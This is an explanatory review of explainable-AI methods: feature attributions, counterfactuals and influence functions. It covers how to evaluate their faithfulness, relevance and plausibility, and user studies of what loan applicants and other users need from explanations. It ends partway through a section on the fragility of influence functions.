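# How well explanations from explainable AI methods meet users' needs and fit the case explained

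## Explanation methods and what is asked of them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to people. Much of it concerns models too complicated to read. In a simple linear model, a person can look up the weight on each input. Deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees carry out so many operations that nobody can learn an input's role by inspecting the parameters, as Chen, Covert and colleagues point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). An explanation method takes such a model, and usually one case, and returns an account of the model's output, such as a heatmap over an image, a changed version of the case, a set of training examples or a written reason. Researchers have produced many of these methods but agree little on how to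 tell whether an explanation is good, since it can be accurate about the model and still be no use to the person who asked for it.

### A refused loan

Consumer credit is a standard example in the field, partly because the law already requires explanations. A US creditor that turns down an application must give the applicant the principal reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) quotes some acceptable reasons from the regulation's sample form, including "length of employment" and "no credit file".

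*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a made-up applicant with four bad entries on file. The bank's model computes a score that rises with the risk of default. Compared with a customer the bank would approve, late payments raise this applicant's score by 3 points and recent credit inquiries raise it by 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of the credit limit together add another 4 points, though either alone would add nothing. To complete the case, suppose the score is 3.5 points above the level at which the bank refuses.

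A feature attribution is an explanation that scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Under the usual way of calculating it, the two entries that matter only in combination split their 4 points evenly:

| Entry on file | Attribution | Fall in score if only this entry were good |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Heavy use of credit limit | 2 | 4 |
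| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |

If the bank has room for two reasons, it will name late payments and inquiries.

A counterfactual is a changed version of the case that would have received a different output. The bank could tell the applicant that they would have got the loan if they had been using less of their credit limit, with everything else the same. This is true because the change takes off 4 points, and 3.5 would have been enough. Credit limit use was near the bottom of the attribution's list.

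An example-based explanation consists of training examples that affected the output. The bank might describe earlier borrowers with short credit histories and nearly exhausted credit limits who failed to repay. *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) gives a simpler version, in which the bank points to a previous customer with the same salary who was refused a loan of the same size. That customer's case is similar to the applicant's, but it may not have had much effect on the model.

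### How the explanations are produced

Feature attributions come from comparing the model's outputs on different versions of the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on inputs close to the case and uses the simple model's weights as the attributions. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses an idea from game theory. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. Each employee's credit is a weighted average of the extra profit that the employee brings to every possible group of colleagues. In SHAP, features take the place of employees, but a model cannot run with an input missing, so the method must fill the gap, often with a value from a reference case. The choice of reference can greatly change the attributions. In one of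 their examples, a model takes in height, weight and gender, and the reference value for each is zero. Being male receives an attribution of 0 if the programmer has coded men as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent. For an image, the attributions are shown as a heatmap of colours laid over the pixels.

To find a counterfactual, software alters the entries in the case, runs the model on each altered version, and searches for the smallest alteration that yields the desired output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the method for automated decisions about people. In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have got it on £45,000. Because pounds of income and years of employment have no common unit, they measured the size of each change relative to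 how widely that feature varies in the data. They also thought that several different counterfactuals would often help more than the single nearest one. The search uses only the model's outputs, so a bank can provide counterfactuals without revealing how its model works.

Example-based explanations require access to the training data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from statistics to trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. An example's influence is the estimated change in the model's loss (its error) on a case if that example were removed from the training data. Because retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, the method estimates how giving one example slightly more weight would shift the model's parameters, and how that shift would change the loss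 on the case. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) scores examples so that a positive score means removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative score means removal should raise it. For the refused applicant, a similar borrower who defaulted would probably score positive, and a similar borrower who repaid would probably score negative. The effects are small because one example among millions rarely changes much, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, so the scores are useful mainly for ranking the examples.

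All of these accounts concern one output. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) calls such explanations local, and calls explanations of the whole model's behaviour global. In a linear model, the weight on income describes the model in general, while that weight multiplied by the applicant's income is income's contribution to this one score. The refused applicant needs a local explanation, but an investigator who suspects that the bank discriminates needs a global one, because a single applicant's file will not show whether it does.

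### Intent, relevance, faithfulness and plausibility

*Tell me more* (2024) defines user intent as the user's purpose, motivation or goal in seeking explanations. Arya and colleagues imagine a bank whose users want different things from an explanation. For a loan officer who wants to check the model's recommendation, they recommend showing similar past customers; for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, a contrast based on the applicant's own profile; and for an executive who wants assurance that the model is reasonable overall, a simpler model that approximates the original. A person's role does not determine their intent, though. Wachter and colleagues list three aims that one applicant might have: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to get a better result next time.

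An explanation is relevant to the extent that its content bears on the particular case in a way the user can recognise. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) use the word more broadly in *Interpretable machine learning*, for insight that a particular audience gains into a chosen problem, but they also leave the audience to judge what is relevant. A past borrower whose business loan was fifty times larger than a loan applicant's might have had real influence on the model, but the applicant would see nothing of their own situation in that borrower's file.

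Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should treat it as a matter of degree, because any explanation loses something by simplifying. Measuring faithfulness is difficult, and a thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls it an open problem. Shanklin and colleagues show that common measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders. To measure sufficiency, an evaluator keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation names and checks how much of the output remains. To measure comprehensiveness, the evaluator removes those parts and checks how far the output falls.

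The loan example is enough to produce the conflict, if "removing" an entry means replacing it with the approved customer's entry. The applicant's score is 9.5 points above that customer's. Keeping only late payments and inquiries preserves 5.5 of those points, while keeping only late payments and credit use preserves 3, so the notice that names inquiries scores better on sufficiency. But removing late payments and inquiries lowers the score by 5.5 points, while removing late payments and credit use lowers it by 7, so the notice that names credit use scores better on comprehensiveness. The measures disagree even though the model is fully known, because they are based on different ideas of what a reason is.

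Plausibility has two meanings in this literature. The more common one is how reasonable an explanation looks to people, or how closely it matches an explanation a person gave. Researchers measure it by asking people to judge the explanation or, according to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), by computing the overlap between the features in the explanation and those that human annotators marked as important.

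Counterfactual plausibility is how believable and sensible the changed case is. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes plausible counterfactuals as ones people would find realistic, comprehensible and appropriate. It reports that researchers disagree about what makes them plausible. Some stress closeness to the original case, and others stress how typical the changed case is of its domain. Keane and Smyth cite advice to earn $1 million, or to change gender, as classic failures. The million-dollar advice shows why the meanings of plausibility need separate names. Income is a reasonable ground for a lending decision, so the explanation is plausible in the usual sense, but the applicant it describes is not believable.

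### How the properties come apart

The two-reason notice is faithful in one defensible sense, since late payments and inquiries do carry the largest shares of the score. It suits an applicant who wants to know what counted most, but not one who wants to change the outcome, because clearing up either entry alone would leave the application refused. Shanklin and colleagues add a worse possibility: if the credit-use entry were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. They do not conclude that banks should rank reasons by what each correction would achieve alone. If a penalty applies when either of two entries is bad, and both are, fixing only one changes nothing, so such a ranking would give no weight to either.

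The opposite failure is a plausible explanation that is unfaithful. If a bank's model rejected a loan applicant because of a protected characteristic, the bank could say that the applicant's income was too low, and the applicant would have little reason to suspect otherwise. US law aims to prevent this. Its official interpretation requires creditors to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered", and lawmakers hoped that having to explain their decisions would make creditors discriminate less. The consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement remains in force.

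The same result can occur without dishonesty. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, generates a text to accompany the model's decision. These texts can be convincing, but they are not guaranteed to reflect how the model decided. Similarly, one method in the IBM toolkit learns from past loan officers' explanations and returns new ones in their language. A current officer may well find these natural for reasons that have little to do with the model.

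Faithful explanations can also look wrong. Suppose an attribution gave most of the weight to the weekday of a loan application. The model might really depend on the weekday, or the explanation method might be wrong, and a loan officer could not tell which from the explanation alone. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about heatmaps, and adds that a reassuring heatmap is no safer, since people may trust a flawed model because of it. A plausible explanation of a wrong output, such as a sensible-sounding reason for refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it, is misleading.

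### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers were judging explanations by "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation and asked that a study's claims match the level of its evaluation. Who takes part and what the experimenters record determine which of the properties above each level can assess, though Doshi-Velez and Kim did not sort the levels by those properties.

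Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. A bank might send different kinds of notice to actual applicants and count how many find errors in their files or later qualify. Only this level directly tests whether an explanation serves the user's intent, and it can also show whether people recognise the content as relevant to their own case. A poor result is harder to interpret. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why do explanations fail?* that success requires an accurate model, a faithful explanation that addresses the user's needs, and a user who understands it, so the fault may lie in any of these.

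Better decisions by users do not establish that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

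Human-grounded evaluation asks people, often without special expertise, to do a simplified task. Volunteers could read invented loan files and choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's decision, or name a change that would reverse it. Choosing between explanations measures plausibility, and volunteers can also judge counterfactual plausibility if asked a suitable question. They can judge relevance only as far as they can imagine being the applicant, and the experimenter assigns their intent. Ratings cannot measure faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Prediction tasks come closer to measuring it because they check people's conclusions against the model's outputs, though a volunteer may also guess correctly from general knowledge of lending.

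Functionally-grounded evaluation uses only computed measures. It is the natural level for testing faithfulness, since software can alter inputs and record the model's response thousands of times, although measures can conflict, as the loan example showed. It is also inexpensive, and Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with such measures, which they sorted into 41 groups. For the other properties, a computed measure is only a substitute for people's responses. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such substitutes most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, but that step is often missing. For example, *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reported no user studies confirming which measure of distance between cases matches people's own sense of distance. A bank could calculate that distance for every counterfactual it issues and still not know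 whether applicants believed the advice or wanted advice at all.

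## What users want to know and what an explanation can tell them

Most studies of what people need from an explanation begin with the questions they ask. If a rejected loan applicant asks why a neighbour with the same income was approved, they learn little from a list of the factors that most affected their own application, even if the list accurately reflects how the model decided. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a catalogue of such questions, the XAI question bank, and several later studies build on it.

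### Nine kinds of question

Liao and colleagues started from the kinds of explanation that existing methods could produce and wrote down the questions each kind could answer. Four of these questions (how, why, why not and what if) came from earlier research on devices that respond to their surroundings. They drew two more from the methods: "how to be that" (what change to the case would give a different output) and "how to still be this" (what changes would leave the output as it is). Questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance bring the total to nine.

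Twenty designers at IBM were interviewed to see how well the question bank covered real products. The interviews yielded 170 questions that users had asked or might ask, and 124 of them fitted one of the nine categories. Of the other 46, nearly half made sense only for a single product. The rest were about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean, why it uses a particular feature, and how other people have fared with it.

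The designers often put "why" first among users' questions, and said that users mostly ask it after a surprise. Surprised users had expected a different result, so they usually also want to know why they didn't get it, and the available methods were bad at explaining this. One designer complained that LIME would give a garment's boot cut as the reason for poor predicted sales, but would not show whether a skinny cut would have sold better.

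Questions about changing the case came up only three times. That is weak evidence that people do not want to ask them, because few commercial products offered such explanations, and earlier research suggested that people ask for more kinds of explanation once they know about them. The question bank also reflects what designers at one company believed about their users. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Sipos and colleagues that applied and extended the bank with end users.

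In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the question bank into a guide for product teams that matches each question to explanations that could answer it. The first two columns below condense that guide, leaving out the questions about data and output. The third column is not from the guide.

| Question | Explanation that can answer it | What the answer leaves open |
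|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | Feature attribution, a rule the case satisfies, or similar examples with the same output | What would change the output |
| Why not another output? | Counterfactual, or typical examples that received the other output | How much each feature counted |
| What if this entry were different? | The model's output on the altered case | What other alterations would do |
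| How could the output change? | Counterfactual, or a near-identical example with a different output | Whether the person can make the change |
| What would keep the output the same? | A rule or range of values that guarantees it | Which features counted most |
| How does the model work overall? | Global ranking of features, or a simpler model that approximates it | Why this case came out as it did |
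| How reliable is it? | Accuracy figures, uncertainty for each output, known limitations | Whether this output is right |

The researchers offer the guide only as a suggestion, and their own trial shows why. They used it with a hospital that wanted a model to predict which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned admission. One participant asked whether she could adjust a patient's care, and the researchers classed this as a question about how to get a different output. A counterfactual would tell her which changes to the patient's record would lower the predicted risk, but she wanted to know what would lower the actual risk. If the model had learned that people on many medicines often end up in hospital, removing a medicine from the record might lower the predicted risk, even if stopping the medicine would harm the patient. An explanation of the model alone can't answer her question,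 although the wording fits the category.

### From questions to intents

Two people can ask the same question for different reasons. A designer of supply-chain software told Liao, Gruen and Miller that managers ask why a delivery will be late because the reason determines what they do next. They can do nothing about the weather, whereas a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. *Tell me more* therefore starts from the purpose behind the question. Its Intent Fulfilment Framework distinguishes five intents:

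- effectiveness: finding out how well the system performs
- actionability: finding out what to do about the output, possibly to change it
- compliance: checking the system against laws, ethical standards or other principles
- transparency: understanding how the system reaches its decisions
- debugging: finding its defects and limitations

Each intent maps to a set of questions, and each question to one or more types of explanation. If several types would work, the framework recommends one and describes how the others can follow it. A follow-up can complement the original explanation, replace it with a different kind, or validate it. In a sample conversation, a rejected loan applicant asks why and receives a feature attribution, then text that complements it. The applicant next asks what to change, receives a counterfactual, and validates it by looking at a similar past case.

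The researchers drafted the framework from earlier publications and revised it in workshops with two companies, one building a fall detector for homes and the other a system that finds fractures in arm X-rays. For a user study with a loan chatbot, three researchers who had applied for loans themselves chose six questions covering three of the intents. They then recruited people online to play applicants. Of the 54 whose results they kept, 25 received only the recommended explanations and 29 could also follow up.

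People with follow-ups gave more positive answers on a satisfaction questionnaire and wrote more favourable comments. They also spent longer with the chatbot, about 18 minutes on average compared with less than 13. But both groups used the framework, so the study did not test whether its pairing of intents with explanations is good. It also did not isolate the value of following up, because everyone in the group with follow-ups automatically received written notes on each explanation, and several people in the other group complained that they had too little text. The paper compares the groups by subtracting one count of answers from the other, although the group with follow-ups had four more people. The questionnaire measured satisfaction but did not check whether people had understood the explanations correctly.

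### Faults of the system and mismatches with the user

Even a well-chosen explanation can fail. Bove and colleagues divide failures into those that come from the system and those that arise when a person interprets the explanation. In the first group, the model's output may be wrong or the explanation may be unfaithful. They call both cases misleading, although the term usually refers only to a plausible explanation of a wrong output.

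Explanations can also be inconsistent. Parts of one explanation can conflict, similar cases can receive different explanations, or two methods can disagree about the same case. For the borrower with four bad entries, the attribution ranked late payments first, while the counterfactual changed credit use. Both explanations were correct, but an applicant who received both might well think one was wrong.

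Bove and colleagues describe three failures on the user's side that can occur even when the output is right and the explanation is faithful. First, the explanation may take a form the user did not want. Doctors in a design workshop for a diagnosis tool, for example, said they would rather see alternative hypotheses than the feature attributions it provided. Second, the explanation may conflict with what an expert already knows, which is sometimes useful because it can expose a fault in the model. Third, the user may draw an inaccurate conclusion from a sound explanation, which Bove and colleagues attribute to cognitive biases.

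They recommend testing faithfulness before anything else, because developers can do this without users and it helps them trace other problems. The two sides can't always be separated, though. When similar cases receive different explanations, the cause may be the explanation method, abrupt changes in the model's behaviour, or a person's idea of which cases are similar.

### Conclusions outside an explanation's scope

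It is hard to blame users alone for inaccurate conclusions, because explanations rarely come with a statement of what they leave out. An explanation's explanatory scope is the set of conclusions it can support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could tell where that scope ended. They showed 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four kinds of explanation of models that predicted the risk of a disease. The models were simple enough for every explanation to be faithful, so any misunderstanding had to come from how people interpreted the explanations.

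For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, a chart of each feature's overall importance to the model could not show whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk. Participants were better at reading what an explanation contained than at noticing what it lacked. They understood the importance chart, and a plot of how two features affected the output, better than they understood counterfactuals, but were also more likely to read too much into the chart and the plot. Participants who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell.

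Asking people only whether an explanation is clear would miss this problem, and might favour the explanations that people over-read. The study could not show how the mistakes arose, because participants only ticked answers. The researchers looked into that in a later study, where they also tried to correct the mistakes.

### Nine people and a credit score of 31

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a neural network on real credit data and presented it as a system for deciding whether to raise someone's credit card limit. The model used six features, including the number of loans a person had held, their rate of on-time payments and the months since they last applied for credit. It scored each applicant from 0 to 100, and those with 50 or more got the increase, so an applicant called Alex, who scored 31, did not.

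The researchers interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each saw three explanations of Alex's score, one at a time: a SHAP feature attribution, a counterfactual, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which showed how the score would change as one entry varied while the others stayed fixed.

For each explanation, the interviewer asked which three features had mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, whether raising it would help, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions. When the answer was there, people generally found it. When it was not, they seldom said so, and worked out an answer from assumptions of their own:

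- All nine ranked the features by the steepness or shape of the curves, which show how the score would respond to changes and not what produced the current score.
- Seven took the features in the counterfactual to be the most important ones, although a feature can appear there because altering it is an efficient way to reach 50.
- Four took the size and sign of a feature's attribution as a guide to what would happen if the feature changed.

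All nine also assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

One participant in the last group reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, "their values were low and we need to increase them". To see why this does not follow, suppose a model awards points for the number of loans someone has held, regardless of the rest of the file. It gives 3 points for one loan, 8 for three, 12 for five, 3 for eight and 1 for ten, and the average applicant gets 8. The attribution is the applicant's points minus the average:

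| | One loan | Eight loans |
|---|---|---|
| Points now | 3 | 3 |
| Attribution | 3 − 8 = −5 | 3 − 8 = −5 |
| Points with two more loans | 8 | 1 |
| Effect of two more loans | +5 | −2 |

Both applicants would see the same negative bar, yet two more loans would help one of them and harm the other. In general, if *g*(*x*) is the number of points for *x* loans, the attribution is *g*(*x*) minus the average of *g* over other applicants, while the effect of adding *d* loans is *g*(*x* + *d*) − *g*(*x*), so neither determines even the sign of the other. With a reference group that averaged 2 points, both bars would change to +1, but the effect of another loan on each applicant's score would not change.

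A curve would show that effect, but it would hold everything else on the file constant. That would be unrealistic for Alex, since people normally have to apply for a loan, and applying would reset the months since Alex last applied for credit.

Xuan and colleagues call explanations like these leaky, borrowing a term for software that hides complexity until someone needs to know about it. Whether an explanation is leaky depends on the question. An attribution works well for someone who wants to know what lowered the score, but it is leaky when the same person uses it for advice.

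Researchers can also misjudge the scope of an explanation. To work out how Alex could reach 50, all nine participants added up the effects shown on separate curves, and the study counts this as a question that the curves can answer. But each curve holds the other entries fixed, so adding the effects gives the right total only if the entries do not interact. For the borrower with four bad entries, correcting either the credit use or the short credit history alone would take 4 points off the risk score, but correcting both would also take off only 4, not 8.

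### Why more explanations did not correct the mistakes

Missing information did not seem to be the only problem. In the second part of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations side by side on a dashboard. Together, the explanations contained the information needed for all four questions, but participants tended to rely on the one they found most intuitive and use the others as support. One participant ranked the features from the curves, noticed that the attribution seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves could rank features. Another could not make sense of the attribution and ignored it.

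This complicates *Tell me more*'s proposal to validate one explanation with another. Two explanations can suggest the same answer by coincidence when only one is evidence for it. A follow-up explanation is a useful check on a conclusion only if the user knows that both explanations are relevant to it.

In the last part, participants questioned a chatbot about one of the explanations. Like TalkToModel and other conversational explanation systems, it matched each typed question to a method that could answer it. Participants found the information more easily but often kept their earlier beliefs. One still thought the features in a counterfactual were the important ones, even after seeing the attribution. Another learned that attributions rank features but said they would still prefer the curves for ranking them. The chatbot had answered correctly but did not explain why the explanation they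 had first relied on could not provide that answer.

### Testing the Explanation Navigator

The researchers then built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, to make that correction. A language model identifies what the user is asking and compares it with a written record of the current explanation's purpose, workings and limits. If the explanation cannot answer the question, the chatbot says why, then shows one that can and explains why it is suitable. Separate software computes the explanations, so the language model does not make up the numbers. When the researchers checked 100 of the queries, the chatbot had chosen the right tool for 83.

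The online test of the Navigator had 316 participants. Half saw attributions and half saw curves, and each half had three groups. One group saw only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. The second could also question a limited version of the chatbot, which pointed out what the explanation could not support but did not offer a different one. The third used the full Navigator. The chatbot groups practised on two applicants, asking at least five questions about each.

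Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The explanation on the screen could settle four of them. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation", and people chose it this often:

| | Attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

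The share of correct answers was very low at first. Random guessing among the three or four options would have got about 28% of these questions right in the attribution groups. Learning about the limits raised the share of correct answers by 21 percentage points for attributions and 18 for curves. Also seeing a suitable explanation raised it by a further 16 and 26 points, respectively. The researchers suggest that the second explanation helps by contrast, because someone who has seen what a ranking of features looks like can more easily see that a curve is not one.

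The Navigator raised accuracy on the questions that the explanation could answer by about 13 points for both kinds of explanation, from 67.6% to 80.4% for attributions. If participants had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on these questions.

For attributions, the paper reports overall accuracies of 49.3%, 61.5% and 76.0% in the three conditions, but with four answerable questions and six unanswerable ones, they should be about 44%, 61% and 72%. The conditions rank in the same order either way. For curves, the paper reports 40.1%, 49.2% and 72.0%.

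Comparing either chatbot with the explanation alone probably overstates the effect of the chatbot's replies. The chatbot groups also read an introductory page that gave them the goal of identifying what the explanation could and could not provide, and they spent five or six minutes longer on the study. Comparing the two chatbots is fairer, because both groups read that page and took about the same time. About 78% of the questions that people typed went beyond the explanation in front of them, but this result is hard to interpret because some of the questions suggested on the page did too.

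For attributions, people who heard only about the explanation's limits rated it as less detailed than those who heard nothing, while those who used the full Navigator did not. A company that wanted good ratings would therefore have a reason not to disclose what its explanations leave out. Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly between groups, even though the groups differed greatly in what they had understood.

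The test came straight after the practice, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts. The experiment covered only two kinds of explanation and one credit task. People using the full Navigator still made mistakes on more than a third of the questions that the explanation could not answer.

### Whether matching is enough

A simple way to design an explanation is to find out the user's question, look up the method that answers it and show the result. The evidence supports this as a first step. In the interviews, every participant could read a ranking from the attribution and a set of changes from the counterfactual. A suitable explanation will probably be enough for someone who only wants that question answered.

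However, people do want more, and they tend to look for it in the explanation they already have. So far, the evidence that a matching chatbot fails to correct the resulting mistakes comes only from nine interviews. The 316-person experiment did not test this because no group received matched explanations without a statement of limits, and such a group might have done nearly as well as the one using the full Navigator. The experiment does show that stating the limits works better with a matched explanation than without one.

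Matching explanations to questions can also make people too ready to agree with the model. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) used the question bank to pair six kinds of question with five explanation methods. Their 306 participants judged loan applications, first alone and then with the model's advice and access to the explanations through a dashboard or a conversational system. The conversational system brought limited gains in understanding and trust, but people followed the advice too readily with both systems, and more so when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect that asking questions and getting fluent answers made people overestimate how well they understood the model.

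Some needs do not correspond to any question in the bank. For *Identifying XAI User Needs*, Kim, Maathuis and colleagues interviewed staff at two financial companies, one that assesses business loans and one that detects insurance fraud. Both companies' systems already displayed the main factors behind each score, which is the standard answer to "why". An engineer at the fraud company said that claim investigators understood the model's decision but asked, "what do you want me to do with this?" Interviewees there also wanted the separate factors joined into a story of how the fraud might have happened. Nobody at the lender mentioned this need, probably because checking a loan is more about going through the factors one by one. Only one of the 73 user studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed had evaluated whether explanations were actionable.

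### Who decides what the user wants

Much of this research relied on other people to say what users want to know. Designers supplied the questions for the original question bank, and three researchers chose the loan applicants' questions for *Tell me more*. The interviews at the fraud company were with developers and consultants, not claim investigators. These people may know the users well, but they also know what the system can do, which makes it tempting to conclude that users want what it already provides.

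Asking users directly is better, but He and colleagues note that not everyone can put their needs into words. In the hospital project, the nine doctors and research nurses each came up with 3 to 12 questions, and those with more experience of AI tended to ask more, on a wider range of subjects. Liao and colleagues suggest in their guide that teams may set priorities by counting the questions in each category, but this would give the most weight to the people with more AI experience, who needed the least help. They also advise asking people why they want to know something and what a good answer would look like, which is more useful. Either question could have revealed that the participant who asked about adjusting care was interested in the patient and not the prediction.

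When designers can't ask people what they want to know, they may infer it from each person's role. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) sort people into developers, operators, validators such as auditors, and subjects, who are affected by the decisions. They suggest counterfactuals for subjects, but not feature attributions. This would suit a loan applicant who wants to qualify next time. But an applicant who thinks the refusal was unfair would learn how to get approved and might never find out what counted against them. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that designing an explanation involves deciding whose understanding matters and who can hold whom to account. A lender that decides this for its applicants has an interest in the result.

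Letting applicants choose from a list of questions would leave more of the decision to them. Some participants in the *Tell me more* study welcomed its suggested questions, but a list can contain only the questions its writers thought of. A conversational system can respond to whatever a person types, but only if they type something. An applicant who has read a negative bar as advice to take out another loan, and is satisfied with that answer, has no reason to ask the question that would let the Navigator correct the mistake.

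## Finding training examples that are relevant to the case

A loan officer checking a refusal may ask to see similar past customers, but has time to review perhaps five of the thousands in the model's training data. Software could pick the five whose records most affected the model's output or the five who most resemble the applicant, and these are often different people. Researchers working on example-based explanations have tried for years to combine the two criteria.

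### From retraining to a formula

Koh and Liang calculate a training example's influence as a substitute for retraining the model without that example. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reproduces their five-step derivation.

Let *z* be a training example, meaning an input with its label, and let *z*ₜ be the case to explain. The model has parameters *θ*, and ℓ(*z*, *θ*) is its loss on *z*. Training finds the parameters that minimise *L*(*θ*), the average loss over all *n* training examples.

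1. The exact effect of *z* is the loss on *z*ₜ after retraining without *z*, minus the loss on *z*ₜ now.
2. Instead of deleting *z*, change its weight by a small amount *ε*, so that training minimises *L*(*θ*) + *ε*ℓ(*z*, *θ*). Each example starts with a weight of 1/*n*, so setting *ε* to −1/*n* deletes *z*.
3. At a minimum the slope is zero. As *ε* moves away from zero, the parameters must shift to keep it there, which requires *H* · d*θ*/d*ε* + *g*(*z*) = 0. Here *g*(*z*) is the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss on *z* rises with each parameter. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply *L* curves. Rearranging gives d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*), where *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of *H*.
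4. The loss on the case changes by its own gradient times the shift in the parameters, so its rate of change is −*g*(*z*ₜ)ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*). The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number.
5. Deleting *z* multiplies this rate by −1/*n*. The estimated change in loss is therefore *g*(*z*ₜ)ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*) / *n*.

Because *n* is the same for every example, researchers usually drop it and use *g*(*z*ₜ)ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*) as the influence score. If the score is positive, deleting the example would raise the loss, so the example supports the case's label.

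To illustrate the formula, suppose a courier company predicts the same delivery time for everyone, based on five past deliveries that took 2, 4, 4, 5 and 15 days. If the loss is half the squared error, the trained model's only parameter is the mean, 6 days. The gradient for any delivery is 6 minus its actual time, and *H* is 1. For a new delivery that takes 8 days the gradient is −2, and for the 15-day delivery it is −9, so the influence of the 15-day delivery is 18 and deleting it is estimated to raise the loss by 18/5 = 3.6. Deleting it would actually lower the prediction to 3.75 days and raise the loss by about 7.

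The estimate is poor because deleting one example in five is not a small change in weight. If each of the five deliveries appeared a hundred times in the data, deleting one copy of the 15-day delivery would raise the loss by 0.0362, and the formula gives 0.0360.

The derivation assumes that *L* is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point and that training has reached it. Logistic regression can meet both assumptions, but neural networks generally don't. Their *H* is also too big to write out. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 25.5 million parameters, it would have more than 600 trillion entries. Software therefore approximates *H*⁻¹*g*(*z*ₜ) once for each case and multiplies the result by the gradient of every training example.

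### Why the same examples keep coming up

The courier's model also shows a problem with choosing examples by influence. The table adds a second new delivery, which takes 3 days and so has a gradient of 3.

| Past delivery | Gradient | Influence on the 8-day delivery | Influence on the 3-day delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4 | −8 | 12 |
| 4 days (two of these) | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 5 days | 1 | −2 | 3 |
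| 15 days | −9 | 18 | −27 |

The 15-day delivery has the largest influence on both, as it would on any delivery the model got wrong. It would still rank first if a clerk had typed 15 instead of 5 by mistake. The estimate is correct, because this delivery did move the prediction more than any other.

In a model with many parameters, an example's score depends on how far it shifts the parameters and how closely the direction of that shift matches the case's gradient. A big enough shift can make up for poor alignment. The examples that shift the parameters furthest tend to be those the model fits badly, such as mislabelled or unusual ones. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured this in *RelatIF* with a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They found the most influential supporting example for each of 10,000 test digits, which gave only 2,704 different examples. On average, the model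 gave these examples' labels a probability of just 0.17.

### Whether the estimates are accurate

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) warned in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that in neural networks the scores may not even predict the effect of deleting an example. They deleted examples one at a time, resumed training the network from where it had stopped, and compared the actual changes in loss with the estimated ones. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

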